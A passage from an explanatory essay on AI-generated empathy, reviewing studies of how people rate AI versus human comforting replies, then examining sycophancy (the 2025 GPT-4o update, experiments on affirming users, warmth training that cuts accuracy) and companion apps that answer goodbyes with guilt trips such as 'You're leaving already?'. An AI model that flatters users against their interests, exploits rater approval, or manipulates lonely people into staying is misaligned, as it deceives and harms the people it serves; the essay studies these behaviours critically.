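In the fourth study, participants each described six of their own experiences for which they would appreciate an empathic response, and chose a human or AI responder for each one. Those who had chosen each source at least once later received one human reply and one AI reply, each to an experience for which they had chosen that source. ChatGPT-4o wrote the AI replies, and a different online participant wrote each human reply.

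The last column of the table shows how much higher participants rated the AI replies on a seven-point scale. The figure for the first study combines ratings of empathy with ratings of how the reply made people feel, and the others are for empathy alone.

| Study | Participants | Writers of the human replies | Human chosen | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, imagined events | 152 online participants | student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
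| 2, imagined events | 196 students | student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3, imagined events, half of them happy | 195 students | crisis responders and selected online writers | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4, participants' own experiences | 148 online participants | unselected online participants | 58.4% | 0.26 |

Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox" because people tended to choose the source whose replies they rated lower. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review by Ong, Goldenberg, Inzlicht and colleagues, reports that people can still prefer humans even when they have to wait for a human reply.

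The preference for humans is real but fairly weak. Participants chose a human 58% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from someone who didn't care. That average combines people with quite different tastes, since about a quarter of participants in the first and fourth studies chose AI for most of their replies.

The ratings also need some caution, because participants never saw the reply they had turned down. A participant in the fourth study might have chosen the AI to respond to a quarrel with a colleague and a person to respond to a parent's illness. If the quarrel was easier to answer well, the AI would get a higher rating even if a person would have answered it just as well.

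The result is less paradoxical than it sounds, because the ratings describe the reply, while the choice may depend on who is behind it. A grieving owner can admit that a chatbot would word its condolences better and still want to hear from a person. Still, the person in this experiment had oddly little to offer. In the first three studies, the "human" was a stranger who had written the reply in advance and would never learn that the participant existed. If people prefer even that, they might prefer a friend much more strongly. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron says he might accept less empathic replies from someone he knows really well.

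### Why people rate AI replies highly and still prefer people

Much of AI's advantage seems to come from the wording. Yin and colleagues suggest that AI made people feel heard by concentrating on emotional support, whereas human responders were quicker to offer practical suggestions. The advantage also depends on the quality of the human writing. When Wenger and colleagues replaced the research assistants' replies with carefully selected ones, AI's lead fell from 0.83 points to 0.18. The events also differed, so the selection may not explain the whole fall, but AI probably does best against people who are hurried or unpractised.

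The AI replies are also more uniform than human ones. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* compares 3,265 replies by six models with 1,290 by people, and sorts their content into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing and validating feelings. One fixed sequence of tactics matched 83% to 90% of the AI replies, or 60% to 83% in a separate sample. A participant who reads one such reply may take the formula for close attention, but may stop doing so after getting the same sequence in response to different problems. Single-reply experiments could therefore overstate how understood people feel by a chatbot they use every day.

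Beliefs about sincerity help explain why an AI label lowers ratings. Rubin and colleagues found that the effect came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's emotions and caring about them. Zhao found a similar pattern, with no significant difference for understanding. An expression of understanding, such as "You sound torn between grief and relief", can be accurate whoever writes it, but "My heart aches for you" is false if the writer has no feelings. People generally believe that AI can't feel, care or be emotionally invested in a relationship, and Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) point out that these qualities are what make social support effective.

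Doubts about sincerity can't fully explain the penalty, though. The AI label on medical advice reduced ratings of its reliability by about as much as ratings of its empathy (*d* = 0.28), and advice about a rash can be reliable without being sincere. Some of the penalty probably comes from general distrust of AI.

Beliefs about effort are harder to interpret. If people value empathy because it is demanding to give, as Perry argues, they should see more effort in human replies. But Wenger and colleagues' participants saw more effort in the AI replies, by 0.78 points on a five-point scale in the second study. They may have been judging how much work such a reply would take a person. Each extra point of perceived effort was associated with a full extra point of rated empathy for human replies, compared with 0.59 points for AI replies. However, the same participants rated effort and empathy together,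 and they may have seen more effort in a reply simply because it seemed kind.

Novelty could raise or lower ratings, because a first-time user might be charmed or put off by a fluent machine, and either reaction could fade. Penn State quotes Cameron as saying that people who use AI more often don't tend to choose AI empathy more. That counts against the idea that people avoid it only because it is unfamiliar. But frequent users may have differed from other people from the start, so we can't infer how the same person's reaction would change as they got used to a chatbot.

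### The argument from illusion

Suppose that the wording becomes so good, and AI so familiar, that people feel just as understood by a chatbot as by a friend. Many critics would still object. In a 2024 comment called *Does It Matter if Empathic AI Has No Empathy?*, Garriy Shteynberg and colleagues take up the question directly, and Wenger and colleagues cite them for the charge that AI's expressions of empathy are deceptive. The objection can be set out in four steps:

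1. People value feeling understood partly because it seems to tell them that someone understands and cares.
2. A chatbot does neither.
3. So a person who feels understood by a chatbot is under an illusion, however pleasant it is.
4. People who act on the illusion may trust the chatbot too much, or neglect relationships in which someone does understand.

A defender can reply that nobody has to be fooled. Wenger and colleagues told participants which replies came from AI, and participants still said those replies made them feel more heard. The title of Thornton's *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026) invokes placebos, which are a useful comparison. A doctor who gives a patient a sugar pill and calls it medicine deceives the patient, but some patients improve even when the doctor tells them what the pill is. A clearly labelled chatbot is like a sugar pill given openly.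 The labelling experiments suggest that it will work somewhat less well than a chatbot that passes for a person, so dishonest companies have a reason to leave the label off.

Knowing the facts doesn't always remove an illusion. Two equal lines can still look unequal after someone has measured them. *Tool or Companion?*, a 2026 paper on preventing psychological harm, describes how users come to take simulated empathy for genuine emotional responsiveness. A user may sincerely say "I know it's only a program" and still feel guilty about closing the app.

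The second step is also too sweeping, because it treats understanding and caring alike. If a chatbot correctly infers from the owner's message that she feels guilty about calling the vet too late, she is right to think the reply fits her, whether or not that amounts to understanding. But her impression that the chatbot is sad with her is probably an illusion, and current evidence can't confirm that it cares. A developer who takes the objection seriously could therefore have the chatbot describe the owner's feelings without claiming any of its own.

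People can be wrong about whether they have been understood. "It makes sense that you have so many complicated feelings right now" would suit almost anyone whose dog has died. An owner who reads it may feel that the chatbot has noticed something particular about her, though it would have sent everyone the same sentence. Researchers could test for this by giving some owners the reply written for them and others a reply written for another owner, after removing names and obvious details. If both groups felt equally understood, the feeling would be weak evidence that the chatbot had understood anybody.

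The fourth step, about downsides, depends on what people do after they feel understood. In the Association for Psychological Science article, Desmond Ong worries about "emotional offloading", in which people who take every problem to AI never learn to handle problems themselves. Loneliness can prompt someone to ring a friend, and a chatbot that relieves it each evening may remove that reason to ring.

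AI-written empathy may also hurt people who write their own messages. Rubin and colleagues found that participants who suspected AI had helped with a supposedly human reply thought it less empathic and supportive. In BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, a press release about the research, Perry warns that messages may lose their perceived sincerity as people begin to assume that AI wrote all of them. If so, a friend who spends an hour on a condolence letter could get less credit for it because other people have chatbots write theirs. Zhao didn't find a significant effect of such suspicions, but the sample was much smaller.

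### What happens over months

Most of these experiments measured how people reacted to a reply within minutes of reading it. They can't show whether people who feel understood by a chatbot are better off months later, and the longer-term evidence is mixed.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* cites research in which people had less anxiety and depression after using a therapy chatbot, and other research linking companion chatbots to growing emotional dependence. A therapy chatbot may teach techniques as well as offer sympathy, so an improvement wouldn't show that feeling understood helped.

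Zhao describes a 2025 survey in which use of AI companions on Character.AI was associated with lower well-being. Some users said the companions gave them emotional support and made them less lonely. Both could be true, because unhappy people may be more likely to seek out a companion, and a survey can't separate that from harm the companion causes.

The evidence is more encouraging when AI helps one person support another. *Human 2.0?*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised trial in which people responding to others in distress received AI-generated suggestions as they wrote. Their expressed empathy increased more than a control group's, especially among those who had found it difficult to express, and the researchers saw no sign that participants relied too much on the tool. The person in distress still hears from another person, but may value the message less if they suspect AI helped write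 it.

Wenger thinks that AI empathy may be most valuable when no human is available. To test that, researchers would need a comparison group that gets no added support. They could recruit people whose dogs had recently died and randomly give some a chatbot, some a line to human volunteers, and the rest neither. Six months later, they could ask about grief, loneliness and how often people saw friends. If the chatbot group had felt understood every evening but were lonelier than those who got neither, the chatbot would have failed even by the recipient-focused standard.

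## When does attention to feelings become sycophancy?

Agreeing with people is an easy way to make them feel understood. Suppose the owner whose dog has died writes that her husband left the gate open, and that she told him he had killed the dog. She adds that he deserved it. The reply "You had every right to say that" would probably feel kinder in the moment than a question about how her husband is coping. But it may also harm her marriage, and her husband may not have left the gate open.

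Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users in ways that sacrifice accuracy or their interests. A chatbot can become sycophantic without being designed to, because training on immediate approval rewards whatever pleases people, and agreement often pleases them even when they are wrong. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them instead of giving better responses.

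### Feelings, beliefs and acts

The owner's message contains three things that a reply could validate.

| | What the owner conveys | A reply that validates it |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling | She is grieving and furious | "That sounds painful, and you sound furious too." |
| Belief | Her husband's carelessness killed the dog | "Yes, this was his fault." |
| Act | She told him that he had killed the dog | "You were right to say it." |

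The owner knows her own feelings better than anyone else does, so a chatbot can usually accept her account of them without being inaccurate. But her belief could be false, because the latch may have been broken. Even if it is true, she may have been wrong to say it to someone who had also just lost the dog.

Some sentences blur these distinctions. "Anyone would be angry with him" sounds like comfort, but it also implies that he did something to deserve the anger. A reply can also move from acknowledging feelings to approving of conduct. In an example from a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the user had become close to a younger man at work whose girlfriend was pregnant. Claude first acknowledged the user's "pain and confusion", and soon added that the decision to keep a distance "shows your integrity". A human reply to the same message called the user selfish and deluded.

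The published version of *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "social sycophancy" for excessive affirmation of users themselves, including their actions and self-image. A chatbot can flatter users this way while contradicting them, for example by answering "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you".

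Agreement isn't always sycophantic. If the owner's husband had promised to shut the gate and forgot, a chatbot can accurately say that he made a mistake. One way to test for sycophancy is to change the facts while keeping the owner's feelings and wishes the same. If the chatbot still blames the husband after she mentions that the latch was broken, it is probably basing its answer on what she wants to hear.

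### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, as well as flattering them.

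OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores an honest reply to the owner 2 points higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 3 points higher. If the thumbs signal counts at half weight, the honest reply wins by 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 points. At full weight, the flattering reply wins by 1 point, even though the system has the same information about the owner.

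OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but this was a poor test because a model that had learned to please users would probably pass it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and the company decided to go by the positive results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

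OpenAI said in its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which produced responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Both explanations come from OpenAI, and outsiders can't check how much each change contributed.

### How often do chatbots take the user's side?

The update was an extreme case, but Cheng and colleagues found the same tendency in 11 models from seven developers, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used three collections of text:

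- 3,027 requests for personal advice, with replies from Reddit users or professional columnists for comparison;
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of which the community had answered with "yes";
- 6,560 statements describing actions that might harm the writer or someone else, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

The models endorsed the user's action in 51% of the Reddit posts and 47% of the harmful statements. The researchers report that the models' endorsement rate on the requests for advice was "48% higher" than the human rate.

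The headline result is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49 is probably a difference in percentage points, the average of gaps of 48, 51 and 47 points. The 48-point gap comes from the advice requests, where human replies affirmed the user 39% of the time. The counts in the preprint show that the models did so about 87% of the time on average, with rates from 77% to 94%. A relative increase of 49% would have put the models at 58%, but they affirmed users more than twice as often as people did on these requests.

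Most replies didn't clearly take a side, and these rates leave them out. When they are included, GPT-5 explicitly affirmed the user in about 39% of its replies to the advice requests, compared with about 12% for people. Two of the smallest models affirmed the user about as rarely as people did.

The comparison with humans also needs care. The human rate on the Reddit posts is 0% only because the researchers chose posts where the community had blamed the writer, so a chatbot that blamed everybody would get a perfect score. Strangers on Reddit can be harsh, and the owner's friends would probably take her side more often, though they might be wrong to do so.

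### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In the first two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to either affirm or criticise what they had done.

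The table shows how the participants who received affirmation differed from those who received criticism, on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the supposed author | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

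"Repair" included apologising, doing something to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the imagined dispute. Among those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirmation.

People nonetheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the sycophantic AI 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. Training a chatbot on ratings like these would make it more sycophantic.

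The first experiment also varied the tone, making some replies sound like a close friend and others like a machine. The more neutral, machine-like tone made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. A chatbot could therefore tell the owner in a flat voice that her husband deserved it, and she might be just as convinced. In the second experiment, participants trusted a reply less when they were told it came from AI than when they thought a person had written it, but knowing this didn't protect them from its influence.

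The effect may come partly from what the replies left out. In the live chats, fewer than 10% of the sycophantic model's messages addressed the other person's point of view, a far smaller share than the critical model's. A chatbot that never asks how the husband is coping keeps the owner's attention on her own grievance, even if everything it says about her is true.

The experiments had no neutral condition, which is an important gap. The critical chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves rather than from flattery making them more confident. The researchers explain that people often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral condition hard to create, but without one we can't tell how far flattery moves people from where they started.

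It is also unclear who was right in the conflicts discussed in the live chats. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous ones, so some participants who became more willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm, since Reddit users had judged the person in the wrong, but participants had less at stake in them. All three experiments measured what people said just after one exchange, not whether they later apologised.

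### Does training for warmth make models less accurate?

When developers train a model to sound friendlier, they may also change what it says. Cheng and colleagues gave their friendly and neutral replies the same content, so even if tone made no difference to people's judgements, that would not show that a friendly chatbot is harmless.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this with five models (GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b). They define warmth as how much a model's replies lead users to infer positive intent. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real user conversations in a warmer style, without changing the replies' meaning or accuracy. They then trained each model to imitate the rewritten replies.

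The original and warm versions answered questions on four tasks covering trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical knowledge. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. The warm models made more errors on all four, with average increases of 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the researchers estimated an overall increase of 7.43 points.

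They also added personal remarks or false beliefs to the questions. In their example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm model says it is sorry they feel that way and agrees.

| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
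| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.24 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Warm models did worst when users were sad or mistaken, which is when a bereaved owner most needs a chatbot to be reliable. The low figure for deference is surprising, because one might expect a sycophantic model to agree more when praised. Perhaps a user who looks up to the model seems to want its answer more than its approval.

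#### Where "10 to 30 points" comes from

The paper's abstract reports a much larger effect, an increase in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points. That range can't describe the averages, since the overall average is 7.43 points and even those for sad or mistaken users are only 11 or 12. It presumably describes particular combinations of model, task and added remark, but the paper doesn't identify them. The effect clearly varied between models. In the plots of the change in performance, the scale extends to a loss of about 6 points for GPT-4o and about 25 for Qwen-32b. The best single number for the typical effect is the overall average of 7.43 points.

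Sycophancy can explain less than half of that loss. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was already about 7 points when users stated no belief and so gave the models nothing to agree with. Only about 4 of the 11 points can come from extra agreement with the user, and the rest needs another explanation.

#### Is warmth to blame?

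Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the effect. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

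In the most important check, the researchers trained "cold" versions of three of the models on the same conversations, rewritten in a direct, concise and unemotional style, to see whether the training would reduce accuracy regardless of style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They also made consistently fewer errors than the warm models, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions.

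That is good evidence that style matters, but it may not isolate the effect of warmth. A direct, concise style might itself improve accuracy, as the improvement in the cold Llama-70b suggests. A fairer comparison would include a model trained on the original replies. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) reports controls that used the same data, drawn from ShareGPT, which Ibrahim and colleagues also used. It attributes much of the loss after this kind of training to "distribution shift", a difference between the new training text and the models' earlier training text, rather than to the warm rewriting. If so, the cold style may have hidden some of the damage that training on the conversations caused.

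Instructing a model to be warm can also reduce its accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects were generally smaller and less consistent than those of training, but when users stated false beliefs, performance fell by up to 14 points in Qwen-32b and 12 in Llama-70b. Because these instructions involve no training data, distribution shift can't be the whole explanation for the loss of accuracy.

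Ibrahim and colleagues say that warmth and accuracy "may not be independent by default", but that other methods of making a model warm may not have the same effect. They also note that their tests could overestimate the problem in real products, which may use more sophisticated training and may seldom get messages that combine distress with a factual question. But they trained their models on fairly ordinary conversations, and more intimate ones might have done more harm.

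#### Warmth inside the model

Research on Claude's internal emotion directions gives another reason not to equate warmth with agreement. Steering Claude along these directions changes how sycophantic it is, but a more loving state doesn't always go with a more agreeable reply.

Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude's replies before and after its training as an assistant, using a message from a user who had cut off their family. The user said Claude was the first presence that really listened, and hoped Claude wouldn't tell them to talk to it less. The earlier version said it was honoured by the user's trust and worried about their isolation, and suggested "maintaining our special connection" while they looked for ways to feel understood. The later version said plainly that it was concerned and called the isolation a warning sign. The "empathetic" and "loving" directions were highly active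 in both versions.

When a user called Claude "basically perfect", the later version replied that this wasn't accurate. Directions such as "jubilant" were less active than in the earlier version, and gloomier ones were more active. Sofroniew and colleagues think training moved the model away from mirroring the user's flattery. They also found it less inclined to hostile emotions such as spite, so its bluntness didn't come from increased aggression.

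The comparison shows that the emotion directions for love and empathy can be highly active while a model tells someone what they didn't want to hear. But it covers only single messages, and it doesn't show that the change in emotion directions caused the change in candour.

### Is the listener model at fault, or the aim?

A chatbot can tell people what they want to hear only if it has some information about what that is. One could therefore blame sycophancy on the chatbot's model of the listener and conclude that chatbots should pay less attention to feelings.

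OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that memory increases it in general. A commentary on the update, *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, predicts that memory will make sycophancy more effective, because the system will be able to tell which answers are sycophantic. For example, a chatbot that remembers months of complaints about the dog owner's husband could predict that the owner would like an answer that blames him.

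But the same memory could help the chatbot disagree with her well. It might record that she hates being lectured and that she regretted the last time she said something cruel to him. A chatbot meant to act for her good could use this to ask, gently, whether she will still be glad next week that she said it.

The GPT-4o update suggests that the aim matters more. OpenAI explained the update's sycophancy mainly by the balance between reward signals, and the ratings in Cheng and colleagues' experiments show why a signal based on approval would favour flattery. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory at the same time, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the reward signals.

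The warm models are harder to explain this way, because they were trained to imitate warm replies whose content was supposed to be accurate, not rewarded for winning users' approval. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate warmth with white lies from human writing, since people often soften the truth when they are being kind. Or earlier training on people's ratings may have taught the models to put harmony before honesty. In both cases, encouraging a warm style could also encourage the habit of accommodating users.

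A mistaken prediction could have the same result. A system might try to help a sad user but wrongly expect that any correction would crush them. The higher error rate with sad users could come from this mistake or from a learned habit, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

Sycophancy seems to come mainly from what developers train for. Rewarding approval directly encourages flattery, while training for a warm style gives a model no particular reason to keep its answers correct. Predicting listeners' reactions more accurately makes a system better at flattery or at telling people the truth in a way they can accept, depending on what it is trained to do.

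### Keeping the warmth and restoring the accuracy

*FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns of conversation, shows a drawback of making chatbots colder, which would be the obvious remedy if attention to feelings caused sycophancy. It scores sycophancy separately from "calibrated validation", which is roughly whether the chatbot gives proportionate recognition to what the user has disclosed, so a chatbot can't do well on both by being curt.

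The researchers compared each model's usual behaviour with its behaviour under two sets of instructions. Both sets told the model to hold its position under pressure and draw proportionate conclusions. The "factual" instructions also asked for a neutral tone, while the "optimal" ones asked it to show proportionate warmth and acknowledge what the user had disclosed. The table gives the rates of sycophancy.

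| Model | Usual behaviour | "Optimal" instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% |

The warm instructions cut sycophancy by about half or more in every model, and the models failed at validation in no more than 2 of 110 samples. The factual instructions reduced sycophancy by a further 5 to 18 points, but the models then failed at validation in 8% to 42% of samples. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, switching from the warm to the factual instructions reduced sycophancy by 17.5 points but increased validation failures by 40.9 points.

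This is the best evidence so far that a chatbot can acknowledge a feeling without endorsing the belief or act that comes with it. But the same researchers wrote the test and the instructions, so the instructions may work better on this test than in everyday conversation. Even with the instructions, Gemini was sycophantic about a quarter of the time. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* also found that prompting alone doesn't reliably eliminate sycophancy.

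Training could go further, though Ibrahim and colleagues consider it an open question whether any method can fully preserve both warmth and accuracy. They suggest rewarding the two together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' responses. A therapist might tell the owner, "You loved him, and you're furious that he's gone. I don't think we know yet what happened with the gate." Training on many replies like this would give a model examples that combine warmth and candour, instead of teaching it to replace one with the other.

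*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* tests "task-aligned adaptive tone", in which the model's tone depends on the task. This approach did better on honesty and sycophancy tests, while explicit training for warmth improved empathy more consistently. Neither was best on every task. Reinforcement learning that rewarded empathy made models more empathetic but weakened their recall of facts and their honesty about beliefs. Projects like RLVER, which rewarded a chatbot only for a simulated user's emotions, could have the same problem.

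To adapt its tone, a model also has to recognise the task. If the owner asks how much of her late dog's medicine she can give her other dog, she needs the right dose, but she is still grieving. A model that classified her message as purely emotional or purely factual would miss either the question or the grief.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, add sycophancy tests to its release process, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when users' ratings looked good. These changes address the cause it identified. It also planned to let users choose between several personalities. This could help people who dislike flattery, but those who most want agreement might choose more of it.

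Users' reactions are unlikely to solve the problem, because users don't dislike all sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for rating chatbots, separates sycophancy into several facets. People view a chatbot more favourably if it scores high on "excitement", but not if it scores high on "obsequiousness". A company that listened only to complaints might therefore remove the grovelling and keep the enthusiasm. The chatbot would stop telling the owner that she is wonderfully perceptive, but it might still tell her enthusiastically that she was right about the gate.

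## When does predicting a listener's reactions become manipulation?

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. A system that predicts reactions well can also get people to do things they hadn't wanted to do. Suppose the owner whose dog died has been chatting in the evenings with a companion app, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. At eleven o'clock she types, "I should go to bed." The app answers, "You're leaving me too?" because it has inferred from her messages that she is lonely and predicted that guilt will keep her typing.

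The owner's sister, who was looking after the dog when he died, also considered how her words would affect the owner. The owner was about to drive two hours home from work, and the sister expected that the news would make it unsafe for her to drive, so she waited until the owner was home to tell her. Most people would call the app's reply manipulative and the sister's delay considerate, although both depended on a prediction of how the owner would react.

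### Definitions of manipulation

Philosophers don't agree on how to define manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most proposals into three families, which define it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. The view that manipulation is hidden influence belongs to the first family, and some philosophers add that manipulators exploit people's weaknesses.

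| Manipulation is... | The app's reply | The sister's delay |
|---|---|---|
| influence that bypasses reasoning altogether | no, because the owner can read it and think | no |
| hidden influence | only if its purpose is hidden | possibly, because she doesn't know about it at the time |
| trickery | yes, because the guilt is unwarranted | no, unless the sister lies |
| pressure short of coercion | yes, because it makes leaving awkward | no |
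| playing on a weakness | yes, her loneliness | no |

The strictest definition of manipulation, influence that bypasses reasoning, excludes almost everything, because few real influences work the way people imagine subliminal advertising does. A looser definition counts any non-rational influence, which would include graphic warnings on cigarette packets and even dressing up for an interview. Massimo Renzo proposes a definition in between, in which a manipulator intentionally interferes with people's efforts to respond to their reasons. The owner is tired, which is a good reason to stop, but the app's reply gets her to weigh that against a need the app probably doesn't have.

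Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally imposing a hidden influence on someone's decision-making. They think people who notice an attempt to influence them can weigh it like any other consideration, so they deny that an obvious guilt trip is manipulation. On their view, it is coercion if the target can't resist, and persuasion by bad reasons if she can resist but gives in. That denial is hard to accept, because guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are among the most familiar examples of manipulation.

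The app's reply can still count as manipulation on Susser and colleagues' account, because the owner can see that it appeals to guilt but probably not that the app inferred her loneliness and picked this line because it keeps lonely people online. They discuss a leaked Facebook document that reportedly described how advertisers could reach teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless". They consider that practice manipulative beyond doubt, though Facebook denied engaging in it. The teenagers would have seen the advertisements without knowing why they appeared at that moment.

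The sister's delay is a harder case for this definition, because the owner doesn't know about it until she gets home. Good intentions don't stop an influence from being manipulative. In one of the paper's examples, someone who wants to drink less sees articles about the calories in alcohol, which friends have posted for that purpose. Susser and colleagues call this manipulation even though the person makes a better decision by their own standards. The sister's best defence is that she didn't steer any decision, since the owner was going to drive home anyway. If she had waited to get the owner to agree to lend her money first, the delay would have been manipulative.

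Requiring that the manipulator exploit a vulnerability also helps. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), a shorter paper by the same three authors, includes this requirement in its definition, whereas the longer paper treats exploiting vulnerabilities as a means of hidden influence. The sister protected the owner at a vulnerable moment and gained nothing from it.

Both cases are easier to explain if manipulation is a form of trickery. According to Robert Noggle, people manipulate others by making their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the relevant ideals, for example by making a belief false or an emotion inappropriate. Guilt about closing an app is inappropriate if the app can't be hurt. The owner wrongly believed for two hours that her dog was alive, but her sister hadn't caused that belief. Her sister would have been lying if the owner had rung to ask how the dog was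 and she had answered "Fine".

Joel Rudinow's definition links manipulation to prediction most clearly. He holds that people manipulate by deceiving someone or by playing on a *supposed* weakness. For the second method, the manipulator needs only a guess about what the target can't resist, and a listener model can provide one.

Every reply affects the owner's feelings somehow, but that doesn't by itself justify the app in choosing the effect. Defenders of "nudges", small changes to how people encounter their options, similarly argue that some influence is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters with the example of a man on a crowded train who can't avoid bumping into people, but still isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

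A practical test is to imagine the speaker explaining the choice of words or timing. The sister can say, "I waited until you were off the motorway," and expect the owner to understand. The app's reply would be much less effective if it included the explanation that lonely people stay longer when they feel guilty.

#### Does the app have to intend it?

Perhaps nobody at the company wrote the line about leaving, and an algorithm tried many replies and kept those that lengthened conversations. Susser and colleagues require intent, so they would not call such a system manipulative unless its designers intended the hidden influence. Michael Klenk proposes instead that manipulators disregard whether their method reveals reasons to the person they influence. By that standard, a system that scores replies only by the minutes they add is manipulative whether or not it intends anything. Klenk's standard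 is more useful for AI because investigators can more easily find out what a company rewarded in training than what a chatbot intends.

### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

The owner's case is invented, but such replies exist. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three collections of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations included a farewell, and longer ones were more likely to have one. A farewell signals to the app that the user is about to leave, which is when a company that earns money from use might want to intervene.

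The researchers then tested six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said something like "I think I'll log off now." They did this 200 times per app and classified the chatbots' answers.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
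| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31.2%. Flourish is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, and its low score shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and about a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Some described physically holding the user back. The researchers don't know whether these replies came from training, developers' instructions or something else. On some apps they talked to popular characters, many of which users may have created, so a clingy reply could reflect the character's design.

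#### Which replies keep people talking?

To measure the effects, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random and could then leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages (average) | Further seconds (average) |
|---|---|---|
| "Goodbye and take care" | 0.23 | 16 |
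| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 |
| Grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let go | 1.59 | 63 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 |

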